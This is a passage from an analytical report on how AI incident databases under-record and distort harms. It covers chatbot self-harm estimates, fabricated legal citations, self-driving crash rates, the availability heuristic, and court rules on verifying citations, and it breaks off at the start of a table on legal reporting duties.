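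Some of the gap could also be real. Fake nudes are easy to make, and one image can reach a whole school. The two readers' agreement on harms across 150 incidents was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions. That makes small differences unreliable, but coding errors probably explain little of a gap of 447 to 79.

The databases' rules would exclude many slow harms even if reporters covered them well. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for an event with a time and place. If a study shows only that a system's decisions favor one group, editors should file it as an "issue", a category for risks and general concerns, until someone identifies the decisions behind the statistic. This is a sensible way to keep vague claims out of a collection of cases, but it means that convincing statistical evidence of widespread discrimination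 can affect the incident count less than one fake video.

### Learning from cases and counting them

The AIID's founders modeled it on aviation, where airlines and manufacturers learn from public reports of one another's accidents. They did not set out to estimate how often AI fails. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a paper by people who run the project, gives the database's goal as reducing the chance that similar incidents happen again. On this view, the entries can be useful without being representative, just as reports of unusual cases in a medical journal can.

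That is a good defense of using the AIID to find out what can go wrong. Even without knowing how many other models have failed, a hospital about to buy a sepsis model can read about the one in Michigan and test its own before relying on it.

Specialist investigators publish what they find after a plane crash, but Richards and colleagues accept that most news reports of AI incidents contain too little technical detail for a developer to avoid repeating a mistake. Their exception is the first case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, which regulators investigated and in which a later study identified 24 separate sources of risk. The AIID has tried to add the missing detail by recording statements from the companies involved, with little success. Editors had labeled 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or user of the system,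 and none of those explained what the company would do differently.

Richards and colleagues suggest studying how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure. For example, Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. When another of its systems harmed an organization, it opened an official investigation within a month. Comparing similar cases doesn't require a representative sample, but Richards and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and it rests on few incidents.

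News reports also give a partial picture of how organizations and authorities respond to AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to list the reported responses to each incident. They added nine types of response, including court action, product restrictions and denial, to an existing classification, and the added types made up between 37% and 42% of the responses in each collection. But lawsuits are public from the start, while companies seldom announce that they have retrained a model or changed their monitoring. Ordinary repairs like these probably make up a much larger share of actual responses than of reported ones.

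Databases can also provide a minimum number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think this holds even for a collection with some duplicates. That is probably true of the total, but less likely to be true for narrow questions. For example, anyone who had reported 77 individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm from AIM would have greatly overstated the number it contained. A careful count of distinct events avoids that mistake, but it is still a count of allegations, many of which no court or regulator has tested.

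A minimum count is most useful for refuting the claim that something never happens. Six cases are enough to show that people have credibly accused chatbots of encouraging self-harm, but they don't help us decide whether the number of such conversations is closer to 600 or to the four million that Mengesha and colleagues estimate.

The defense does not cover ranking harms by their number of entries, because a ranking depends on each kind of harm having a similar chance of being recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that its counts don't show how common each harm is, yet it cites them as the basis for three of its five policy priorities. Those priorities may well be right, but severity is a better argument for them than the number of entries. Sexual images of children, for example, are a severe harm however many there are.

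The learning defense also suits the AIID better than AIM. The OECD built AIM to track incidents in real time and provide evidence for policy. It calls the entries a "useful starting point" and says they probably cover only a subset of incidents. According to its methodology page, it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources. These would bring in failures that no newspaper covered, but a ruling on an event already in the news could create another duplicate unless the software can match the ruling to the news coverage.

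## Does a rising count of incidents mean that AI is doing more harm?

A count of AI incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use does more harm, or because more of the harm gets reported. If each failure appears in the record only once, the count is a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reported fraction

With invented numbers, four different changes can each double the count.

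| What happened | Exposure (uses) | Harm per use | Reported fraction | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| People used the system more | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| The system got worse | 1 million | 2 in 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Reporters paid more attention | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| The system got safer, and use quadrupled | 4 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

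In the fourth row, harm did not change. In the last row, each use became half as risky, but total harm doubled. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the count alone, so they need separate evidence on at least two of the three factors.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for chatbots and self-harm by comparing 2025 with 2024. They counted a conversation as at risk if a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

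| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Conversations at risk (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
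| Undesired responses per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

The first four rows come from the databases. For the rest, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine several sources. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They counted only the roughly 18% who live in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate the number of users across all chatbots. That gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.

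They then applied the 0.15% weekly rate of suicidal conversations from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They inferred from OpenAI's test results that about 60% of responses in such conversations were undesired until July 2025. They put the share at 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and at 8% from October, after OpenAI updated the model.

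On these figures, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating". They use "escalating" when both exposure and harm per exposure rise.

The paper tests how firm its result is by simulating outcomes in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". These are not plain probabilities, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give a chance of about 82% that harm per conversation fell by more than about 5%, the threshold the method uses for counting a change.

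### Problems with the estimate

The 60% figure is probably far too high for ordinary conversations. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counted every response that did not fully comply with its guidelines, not only those that encouraged suicide. The clinicians who judged the responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The true number of seriously harmful replies could therefore be well below 4 million.

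The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is more reliable than either number if the tests exaggerate by the same factor in both years. Some evidence supports this assumption. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the failure rate on OpenAI's self-harm test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, and OpenAI estimates a similar drop of 65% in real traffic. Two other self-harm tests, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), show smaller drops of 47% and 44%.

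The comparison with the older GPT-4o is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues' shares imply that undesired responses fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October model, but the clinicians found a drop of 52%. Using the clinicians' figure for the last three months of 2025 would raise that year's total to about 5 million and harm per conversation to about 0.4, which is still below 0.60.

All these rates come from one company, whose share of chatbot traffic was shrinking. By May 2026, Google had released no comparable data for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. If the other chatbots had started at 60% and not improved, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been about 0.43. Combining that assumption with the clinicians' figure gives a little under 0.5. The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure unless other chatbots got worse. An average could still hide a growing problem among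 teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known deaths. Many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, which grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users.

Total harm was higher in 2025 as a whole than in 2024, but the study's inputs suggest that weekly harm fell sharply in the second half of 2025. In January 2024, 34 million users, a rate of 0.15% and a 60% failure share give about 31,000 undesired responses a week. If use grew steadily, the number reached roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025. By December, 243 million users and an 8% failure share give about 29,000 at the same rate, slightly fewer than in January 2024, although use had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. OpenAI has since worked on recognizing risks that build up over a long conversation, so the 2025 rates may not describe its current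 models.

Dividing the AIID's six cases by 4 million would also not give a valid reported fraction. The six cases involve suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in identifiable people, while the 4 million are undesired replies, most of which probably led to no injury. Calculating a reported fraction for deaths would require the number of deaths to which a chatbot contributed, which nobody knows.

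The tripling of individual cases doesn't show that reporting improved either. If cases had grown in proportion to undesired responses, we would expect about five of the AIID's eight cases to fall in 2025, and six or more would fall in that year by chance over a third of the time.

### Crashes that companies have to report

The method works better when the law specifies what companies must report. Operators of self-driving cars in the United States must tell the road safety regulator about crashes that meet set criteria, such as an injury that puts someone in hospital. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

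Here "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. The mileage is the weakest part of the estimate, because the 2025 total comes from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and an assumed Waymo share of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for that share, 49% based on miles and 68% based on crash reports. Using either figure alone gives a rate of between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, below the 2024 rate in both cases.

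### Why did the court cases multiply?

American rulings on Charlotin's list rose 14-fold, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025. In the formula, exposure is the number of filings drafted with AI, harm per exposure is the chance that such a filing contains an invented citation, and the reported fraction is the share of those flawed filings that lead to a listed ruling.

The best evidence on the second factor is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's rate of fabricated citations fell sharply until mid-2024 and then partly rebounded. A rebound this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). The experiment used 92 prompts based on real filings that contained material invented by AI, so its results should resemble what litigants get.

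Courts deal with whole filings, and one fake citation is enough to cause trouble. If each citation independently has the same chance q of being fake, the chance that a filing with n citations contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Model | Fabricated citations | Filings with a fake, 10 citations each | Filings with a fake, 20 citations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest models | 25% | 94% | Over 99% |
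| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 74% |

Fakes probably cluster in some filings, which would lower these percentages, and careful users remove the fakes before filing. But the table shows that at GPT-4o's rate, doubling the citation list from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the share of filings with a fake, although the model is no less accurate. This matters because Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document.

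Changes in the models can't fully explain a 14-fold rise. Even between the best model of 2024 and the worst of 2025, the rate per citation rose only about fivefold. GPT-5.1 also arrived too late in 2025 to have produced most of the filings behind that year's rulings, and some of the 2024 filings must have come from earlier, much worse models. The rest of the rise must come from wider use, longer lists and better reporting.

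| Possible cause | Evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| More filings drafted with AI | A Stanford study of complaints in one California county | From almost none in 2022 to over a third in 2026 |
| More fabrications per citation | The 92-prompt experiment | Down sharply, then partly back up |
| More citations per document | The same experiment | Up |
| More alert judges and opponents | None | Probably up, by an unknown amount |

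Wider use of AI is probably the largest cause of the increase. Liu and colleagues say cheaper drafting is also likely to increase the total number of filings, which would create more opportunities for errors. Judges may also be catching more invented cases, since a judge who has read about other lawyers' invented cases is more likely to suspect one, but nobody has measured how alert judges have become. Liu and colleagues treat the growing number of incidents as evidence that the problem is not correcting itself. Their experiment supports that view for models up to late 2025, but the growing number of incidents does not, because wider use or more alert judges could explain it.

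The newest models seem to have changed the amount of harm per filing again. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon together invented only two of the nearly 15,000 statute sections they cited. Some models with freely downloadable weights invented more than 10% of theirs. These rates may be lower than they would be for American briefs, because a law numbers its sections in order, which makes them easier to get right than case citations. Still, the results suggest that harm per filing now depends heavily on which model a litigant uses.

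Models that rarely invent sources can still cite real ones that don't support their claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in long conversations about legal cases, research, medicine and coding, and checked whether the cited sources supported each claim. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

Demir tested six inexpensive models on 1,670 passages from court opinions. The models had to choose which holding a cited case stood for, but Demir had removed the correct one and added "none of these" as an option. They still chose a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. If litigants' errors are shifting from invented cases to misused real ones, which are harder to catch, the number of rulings could fall faster than the number of bad citations.

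### Comparing trends when the bias is stable

One way to use a selected record is to ignore its level and look only at its change. If the reported fraction is the same in both years, it cancels out:

(count in year 2) ÷ (count in year 1) = (harm in year 2) ÷ (harm in year 1)

Mengesha and colleagues rely on this idea and note that it requires a fixed way of measuring. That assumption is reasonable for crash reports under unchanged rules, but much weaker for news, where more attention to AI would increase the count even if the harm stayed the same.

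Better reporting is easiest to mistake for more harm when only a small fraction of failures is reported. If 80% of failures already enter the record, better reporting can raise the count by at most a quarter, so a doubling must mean that harm rose by at least 60%. If only 1% enter, a single newspaper investigation or enthusiastic volunteer could raise the fraction to 2%, which would double the count without any increase in harm.

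When reporters tire of a familiar failure, the count can fall even if the harm doesn't. Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 376 by the third quarter. The same fall would appear if litigants invented as many citations as before but judges became a fifth less likely to write about them.

This affects a hopeful conclusion in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, that incidents fell by about 80% relative to AI use from 2023 to 2025. The paper's incident index, which combines incident reports, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, almost quadrupled, while its index of AI use, built from figures such as active users and business spending, grew about 19-fold. The ratio of incidents to use fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two of the data sources.

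The insurance paper treats this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use, with many caveats. It says that in the AI Incident Database, one of its sources, growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention, which could undo the conclusion. Even if harm per use had not changed, the result would be the same if the fraction of incidents that gets reported had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level. Leaving out one source at a time can't rule this out if the remaining sources share the problem. The only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some improvement.

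A change in who reports, or in the questions on the form, can also break the assumption. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime was the first with a section on AI, and it counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. Plotting that figure after a blank for 2024 would make it look like a sudden wave of AI fraud. In Verizon's yearly survey, the number of data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while the number across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organizations supplied data.

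Even if the fraction of each kind of failure that gets reported stays the same, a change in the mix of failures can make the total count misleading. In the earlier invented example, 100 dramatic and 10,000 diffuse failures left 60 entries in the record. Suppose a year later dramatic failures halve to 50 and diffuse ones double to 20,000. The record then has 45 entries, a quarter fewer, although the number of failures has almost doubled. Trends are therefore more reliable for one narrow kind of failure than for AI incidents as a whole.

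### Bounding the answer

Another response is to calculate the best and worst cases for a given share of unreported failures. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend this method, which comes from the economist Charles Manski, for incident databases. They note that the range of possible answers widens as the unreported share grows.

We can calculate how far unreported cases could shift a percentage. Let s be the share of recorded cases with some feature, and ρ the share of all cases that went unreported. The true share is s(1 − ρ) if none of the unreported cases has the feature, and s(1 − ρ) + ρ if all of them do. Solo and small-firm lawyers made up 90% of the entries in Pfefferkorn's study of lawyers with AI-tainted filings. If half of all such cases went unreported, the true share lies between 45% and 95%. If nine in ten did, it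 lies between 9% and 99%, a range too wide to be of much use.

The same approach works for trends. If the reported fraction was between a and b in both years, the factor by which harm changed lies between a/b and b/a times the factor by which the count changed. If the count triples and the fraction stayed between 5% and 10%, harm grew by a factor of 1.5 to 6. If the fraction was between 1% and 10%, the change in harm could be anything from a 70% fall to a 30-fold rise.

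These bounds don't assume that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, but they do require an estimate of the unreported share, or at least limits on it. Surveys can sometimes provide this. Mengesha and colleagues cite evidence that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or consumer organization. They use this rate to scale up FBI complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam often linked to deepfakes, and estimate about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and applying the same rate to both years can't show whether victims have become more willing to complain.

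Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a link. If highly automated systems appear to cause harm three times as often as others, a hidden factor would need to be linked to both automation and harm by a ratio of at least 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4, to account for the whole difference. But the E-value was designed for hidden causes of harm, not for uneven reporting. If the press were only three times as likely to report a failure by a highly automated system, that alone could produce the whole difference.

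Sometimes the evidence is too thin for either approach. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, which was the case for wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. The ACLU had documented two such arrests in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, while the share of US jurisdictions using the software had probably grown. The count may have stayed flat because police had become more careful, or because fewer of the people they wrongly arrested had found out why. It could also mean nothing, since two cases a year are too few to show a trend.

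## Does the selected record change what policymakers fear and do?

The selected record harms policy only if three things are true: vivid cases change what people think is common, policymakers rely on those cases, and the resulting policies are worse than a fuller record would have produced. The evidence for the first is more mixed than people often assume. Officials do act on single cases, but hardly anyone has tested whether AI policy is worse as a result.

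### Strokes, accidents and a newspaper in Oregon

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes an event memorable.

In a classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. Participants chose the likelier cause in each pair and estimated how many times likelier it was. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the league members chose stroke. The students' average estimate was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

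In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to estimate the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. They also counted the deaths reported in the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days spread over a year. The estimates below come from students who had been told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year.

| Cause | Actual US deaths a year | Students' average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
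|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |

The students generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also underestimated homicide, but by a factor of about two, compared with 18 for diabetes. How often the newspaper reported a cause was the best single predictor of how far the estimates differed from the general pattern, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in two groups of students.

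Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 by studying two newspapers on opposite coasts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates of how many died from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the papers. After adjustment for actual deaths, the correlation was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warn that the influence could run the other way, since newspapers may cover what their readers already think is important.

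Lichtenstein and colleagues warned one group that publicity and memorability distort such judgments and asked them to resist the effect, but the group's answers were no better. In another test, they showed people earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked for better ones. Those who were also told about the bias moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who were not. Warning users of an incident database that its counts are unrepresentative may therefore do little to change the impression they get from the counts.

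### Later studies tell a different story

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the 1978 data together with German data from 2005 and Swiss data from 2012 on largely the same causes of death. Pachur ranked the causes by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates, then compared the rankings. Dramatic causes ranked too high in media coverage in all three countries, but too high in people's estimates only in the American data. With the three datasets combined, the evidence was about seven times stronger for no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes than for a difference.

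A better predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew. This suggests that people discount the news when they have better evidence.

Pachur's result seriously challenges the usual story, but it has limits. Rankings can't detect when someone puts the causes in the right order but gets the numbers badly wrong. The samples were also small, at 45 to 85 people each. Pachur leaves open whether news affects how worried people are, or which problems they want the government to deal with. The bias in coverage also seems to persist. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, describe a newer study in which homicide and terrorism overshadow chronic disease in the news.

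People may have less personal experience of AI failures to weigh against the news. Almost everyone knows somebody with diabetes or heart disease, but few know anyone arrested after a false facial recognition match. Chatbots are an exception, because regular users see many of their ordinary mistakes firsthand. If Pachur is right about how people make these judgments, news should distort beliefs about police software more than beliefs about chatbots, though nobody seems to have tested this.

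### Headlines about AI catastrophe

The closest experiments on AI news address a different question, whether stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm it already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

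The existential-risk stories raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

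This is good evidence against a simple form of distraction, in which one fear replaces another in a person's mind. But the participants were members of the public who could rate both dangers as high as they liked, whereas a legislature with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, institutional agendas or regulators' attention.

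The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper adds that a focus on immediate harms can also overlook people in poorer countries.

The experiments also don't show whether reading about one dramatic AI failure makes people think such failures are common. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group a story about a wrongful arrest and another a story about a risk model that slowly loses accuracy, then asking both groups how often each kind of failure happens.

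### How alarm can feed on itself

Even if news has only a small effect on each reader, fear can still spread because people influence one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a fear can grow as more people express it. A striking event usually starts the process. People who know little about the risk take other people's concern as evidence that it is serious. Others have doubts but go along in public to win approval or avoid criticism. The talk makes the danger easier to bring to mind, so it seems more plausible to the next person.

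This process can happen even when everyone acts reasonably. For example, someone who knows nothing about facial recognition is sensible to take notice when two colleagues call it dangerous. But if both colleagues read the same article about an arrest, their warnings rest on one piece of evidence.

Some people try to start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call these people "availability entrepreneurs" and find them in companies as well as campaign groups. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits publicize the largest damages awards, while environmental groups point to disasters such as Three Mile Island. A concern can be justified even when the people raising it have such a motive. GPTZero, which sells detection software, had an interest in finding invented citations in AI conference papers, and the citations it found were in fact invented.

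Invented citations in court have some features of a cascade. Each ruling can produce news stories, which may make other judges more alert and lead to more rulings. Legal databases make the rulings easier to find. Westlaw has added a subject heading for lawyers' use of AI, with 54 entries by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. A judge looking for guidance on AI will probably find plenty about false citations and much less about problems such as an unopposed order that nobody checked. But the number of invented citations has probably grown too, so this pattern doesn't prove there is a cascade.

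### What policymakers have to go on

Mengesha and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people who work on AI risk follow incidents. They consulted 42 of these people between January and April 2026, 31 by video and 11 in writing. Interviewees in several sectors said they relied on news alerts, personal networks and ad hoc searches. Compliance teams in financial firms depended on news links that colleagues shared.

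These people were not a random sample, and only five worked in government. Most of the others were consultants, academics, or staff of banks and campaign groups. Some may advise policymakers, but their answers are only indirect evidence about policymakers. A few said that incidents mattered little to their work because existing rules and frameworks determined what they had to do.

A follow-up questionnaire reached 44 people, 29 of whom had also taken part in the consultation. All 11 respondents from government and civil society said they "very much" needed to keep up with AI risks and harms. Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents had the most trouble telling which risks were growing, but in their table, 23 of the 44 chose the "easy" end of the scale for that task and only 13 chose the "hard" end. Either the table's labels are reversed or many respondents were more confident than they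 should have been, given their reliance on news alerts.

Several of those consulted wanted to use incident data in policy. Government staff said even a minimum count would help with risk assessments and communication between departments. Campaigners thought evidence of rising harm would make them much more persuasive to the few decision-makers who matter. An EU policy adviser said a central source on how risks are changing would support updates to the code of practice under the AI Act. These comments show demand for such figures, but they don't show that the figures have already changed a law.

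International bodies already supply policymakers with figures from the selected record. The OECD published its analysis of media-reported incidents to support "more informed discussions" of AI's effects. The OECD describes the figures as media coverage, but an official could easily take a drop in a theme's share of coverage to mean that the problem is getting smaller.

Single cases have a more visible influence on policymakers. Senator Grassley questioned two federal judges because litigants had found errors in two rulings. In September 2025, parents of teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots testified before a US Senate subcommittee. California enacted a law on companion chatbots the next month. OpenAI didn't publish its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning until the end of October, so lawmakers had begun to act with the deaths as evidence but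 without that estimate. The deaths may not have been the only reason for the law.

### Rules against false citations

Court rules are one way to check whether policy follows the most visible failures. UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Demir describes proposals in two other states. The State Bar of California wants to amend its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Under the Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

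All three would cover an invented case like *Varghese*. They are less clear about a real case that a lawyer misdescribes.

| Rule | Status | Invented case | False quotation | Misstated holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida court rules | Amended in May 2026 | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on what "accurately cited" means |
| California lawyers' rule | Proposed | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on what "accurate" means |
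| Texas filing rule | Proposed | Covered | Covered | Covered if fabricated, unclear if only distorted |

A citation can be accurate in the narrow sense that the name, volume and page are right, or in the broader sense that the case supports the argument. The Texas proposal comes closest to addressing accuracy in the broader sense because it mentions holdings, but a lawyer who exaggerates a real holding could still argue that nothing was fabricated.

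The difference affects how much work a lawyer has to do. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and it takes one minute to confirm that a case exists and 15 minutes to read enough of it to check the holding. The narrow check takes 20 minutes and the full one takes five hours, so a lawyer in a hurry will be tempted to do only the narrow check before signing.

That would also make the rules look more successful than they are. If they eliminated every error except real cases cited for the wrong point, Charlotin's list would shrink by 58%, and the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

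Misstating holdings was already against the rules, however. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Farris* that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts", whatever tools they use. In *Fletcher*, Chief Judge Elrod's court fined a lawyer partly for misrepresenting real cases, without needing a new rule. The new rules therefore leave the ban on misstatements in place and add a reminder and perhaps a simpler basis for punishment.

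A public record of past failures can also help judges. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge, Kenneth Salinger, refused to let the Florida lawyer T. Michael Morgan appear in a case. A federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned Morgan the year before over filings that cited eight nonexistent cases, and Salinger wrote that Morgan had not shown he had learned from his mistakes. This is a reasonable use of the record, though a lawyer who had done the same without getting caught would have faced no such objection.

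It's unclear whether less visible uses of AI in courts have received as much attention as lawyers' briefs, because nobody seems to have counted court rules by the kind of AI failure they address. Demir notes that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. Those policies apply to the courts' own use, which opposing parties can't always check, so rule-makers there have looked beyond lawyers' briefs. In Miami, however, police and prosecutors promised to tell defendants more about facial recognition only after a newspaper investigation.

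If courts do more about AI errors in lawyers' filings than in police investigations, that isn't necessarily a mistake. Judges have direct control over what lawyers file and much less over how police investigate. Checking that a cited case exists takes little effort and prevents a real waste of time. The Florida amendment looks like a sensible response to part of the problem. The evidence isn't enough to show that selection made policy worse, which would require identifying a better rule that courts neglected because of it.

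### When one case reveals thousands

Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that campaigns built on vivid cases often do good by overcoming public indifference and opening debate on long-neglected problems. The Australian and Dutch benefits scandals support this claim, since official inquiries followed the families' stories and press coverage.

One failure can also reveal more when software causes it, because a program applies the same rule to every file, while an official's mistake may affect only one. Once one claimant had shown that Robodebt's averaging produced a false debt, anyone could work out, without sampling other cases, that it would do the same to other people with irregular earnings. This reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, whose answers vary from one conversation to the next, or for an arrest that also depended on a careless detective.

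*Mata v. Avianca* was also a fair warning. Judges around the world have since written about more than 2,000 similar blunders, though in June 2023 it could have been dismissed as one lawyer's mistake. The deaths linked to chatbots also drew attention to a widespread problem. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's weekly rate implied that about 1.3 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Conversations like those the parents described were therefore not rare, although the figure doesn't measure how often the chatbot made things worse.

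Kuran and Sunstein would protect civil servants from sudden public demands and give everyone easier access to scientific information about risks. They say this need not mean more or less regulation. Their approach could work well where experts understand the danger better than the public does, but it would have been a poor remedy for Robodebt, where officials went ahead despite their own lawyers' warnings. More insulation from claimants' complaints might have kept the scheme running longer.

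### Harms that the list leaves out

A selected record can also make officials too calm. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment on why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw a diagram with six kinds of cause, such as battery or fuel problems, plus a category for "all other problems". They estimated what share of failures each kind caused. Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, ignition system and mischief.

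People who saw the full diagram gave "other" 8%. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they should have given it about 47%. They only doubled the 8%, and assigned much of the remaining difference to the causes they could still see. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a further study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

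A list of AI incidents leaves out some kinds of failure. An official who reads it may give too much weight to deepfakes and car crashes, give too little to errors in medical software or benefit decisions, and underestimate the total number of failures. Mengesha and colleagues list four main problems with raw incident counts, including the treatment of missing data as an absence of harm.

Overlooking harms that are missing from the list could matter more than exaggerated fear. When a dramatic case makes officials worry too much, the danger is at least under discussion, and anyone who disagrees can ask for figures. If a harm isn't on the list, officials may never think to ask about it. The evidence comes from students and mechanics and concerns cars, so it is only suggestive, but repeating the experiment with officials and a list of AI failures would be cheap.

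## Which ways of reporting would reveal the missing failures?

Several changes could bring missing failures into the public record, and each addresses a different reason they go missing. Laws can make companies disclose failures they already know about. Confidential reporting can encourage employees to describe mistakes they would otherwise keep quiet about. Random audits find failures that nobody noticed, and automatic checks look for errors when someone relies on an AI system's output.

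### Four legal duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report AI incidents, and California and New York have one each.

| Law | Who must report what | Deadline and recipient | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
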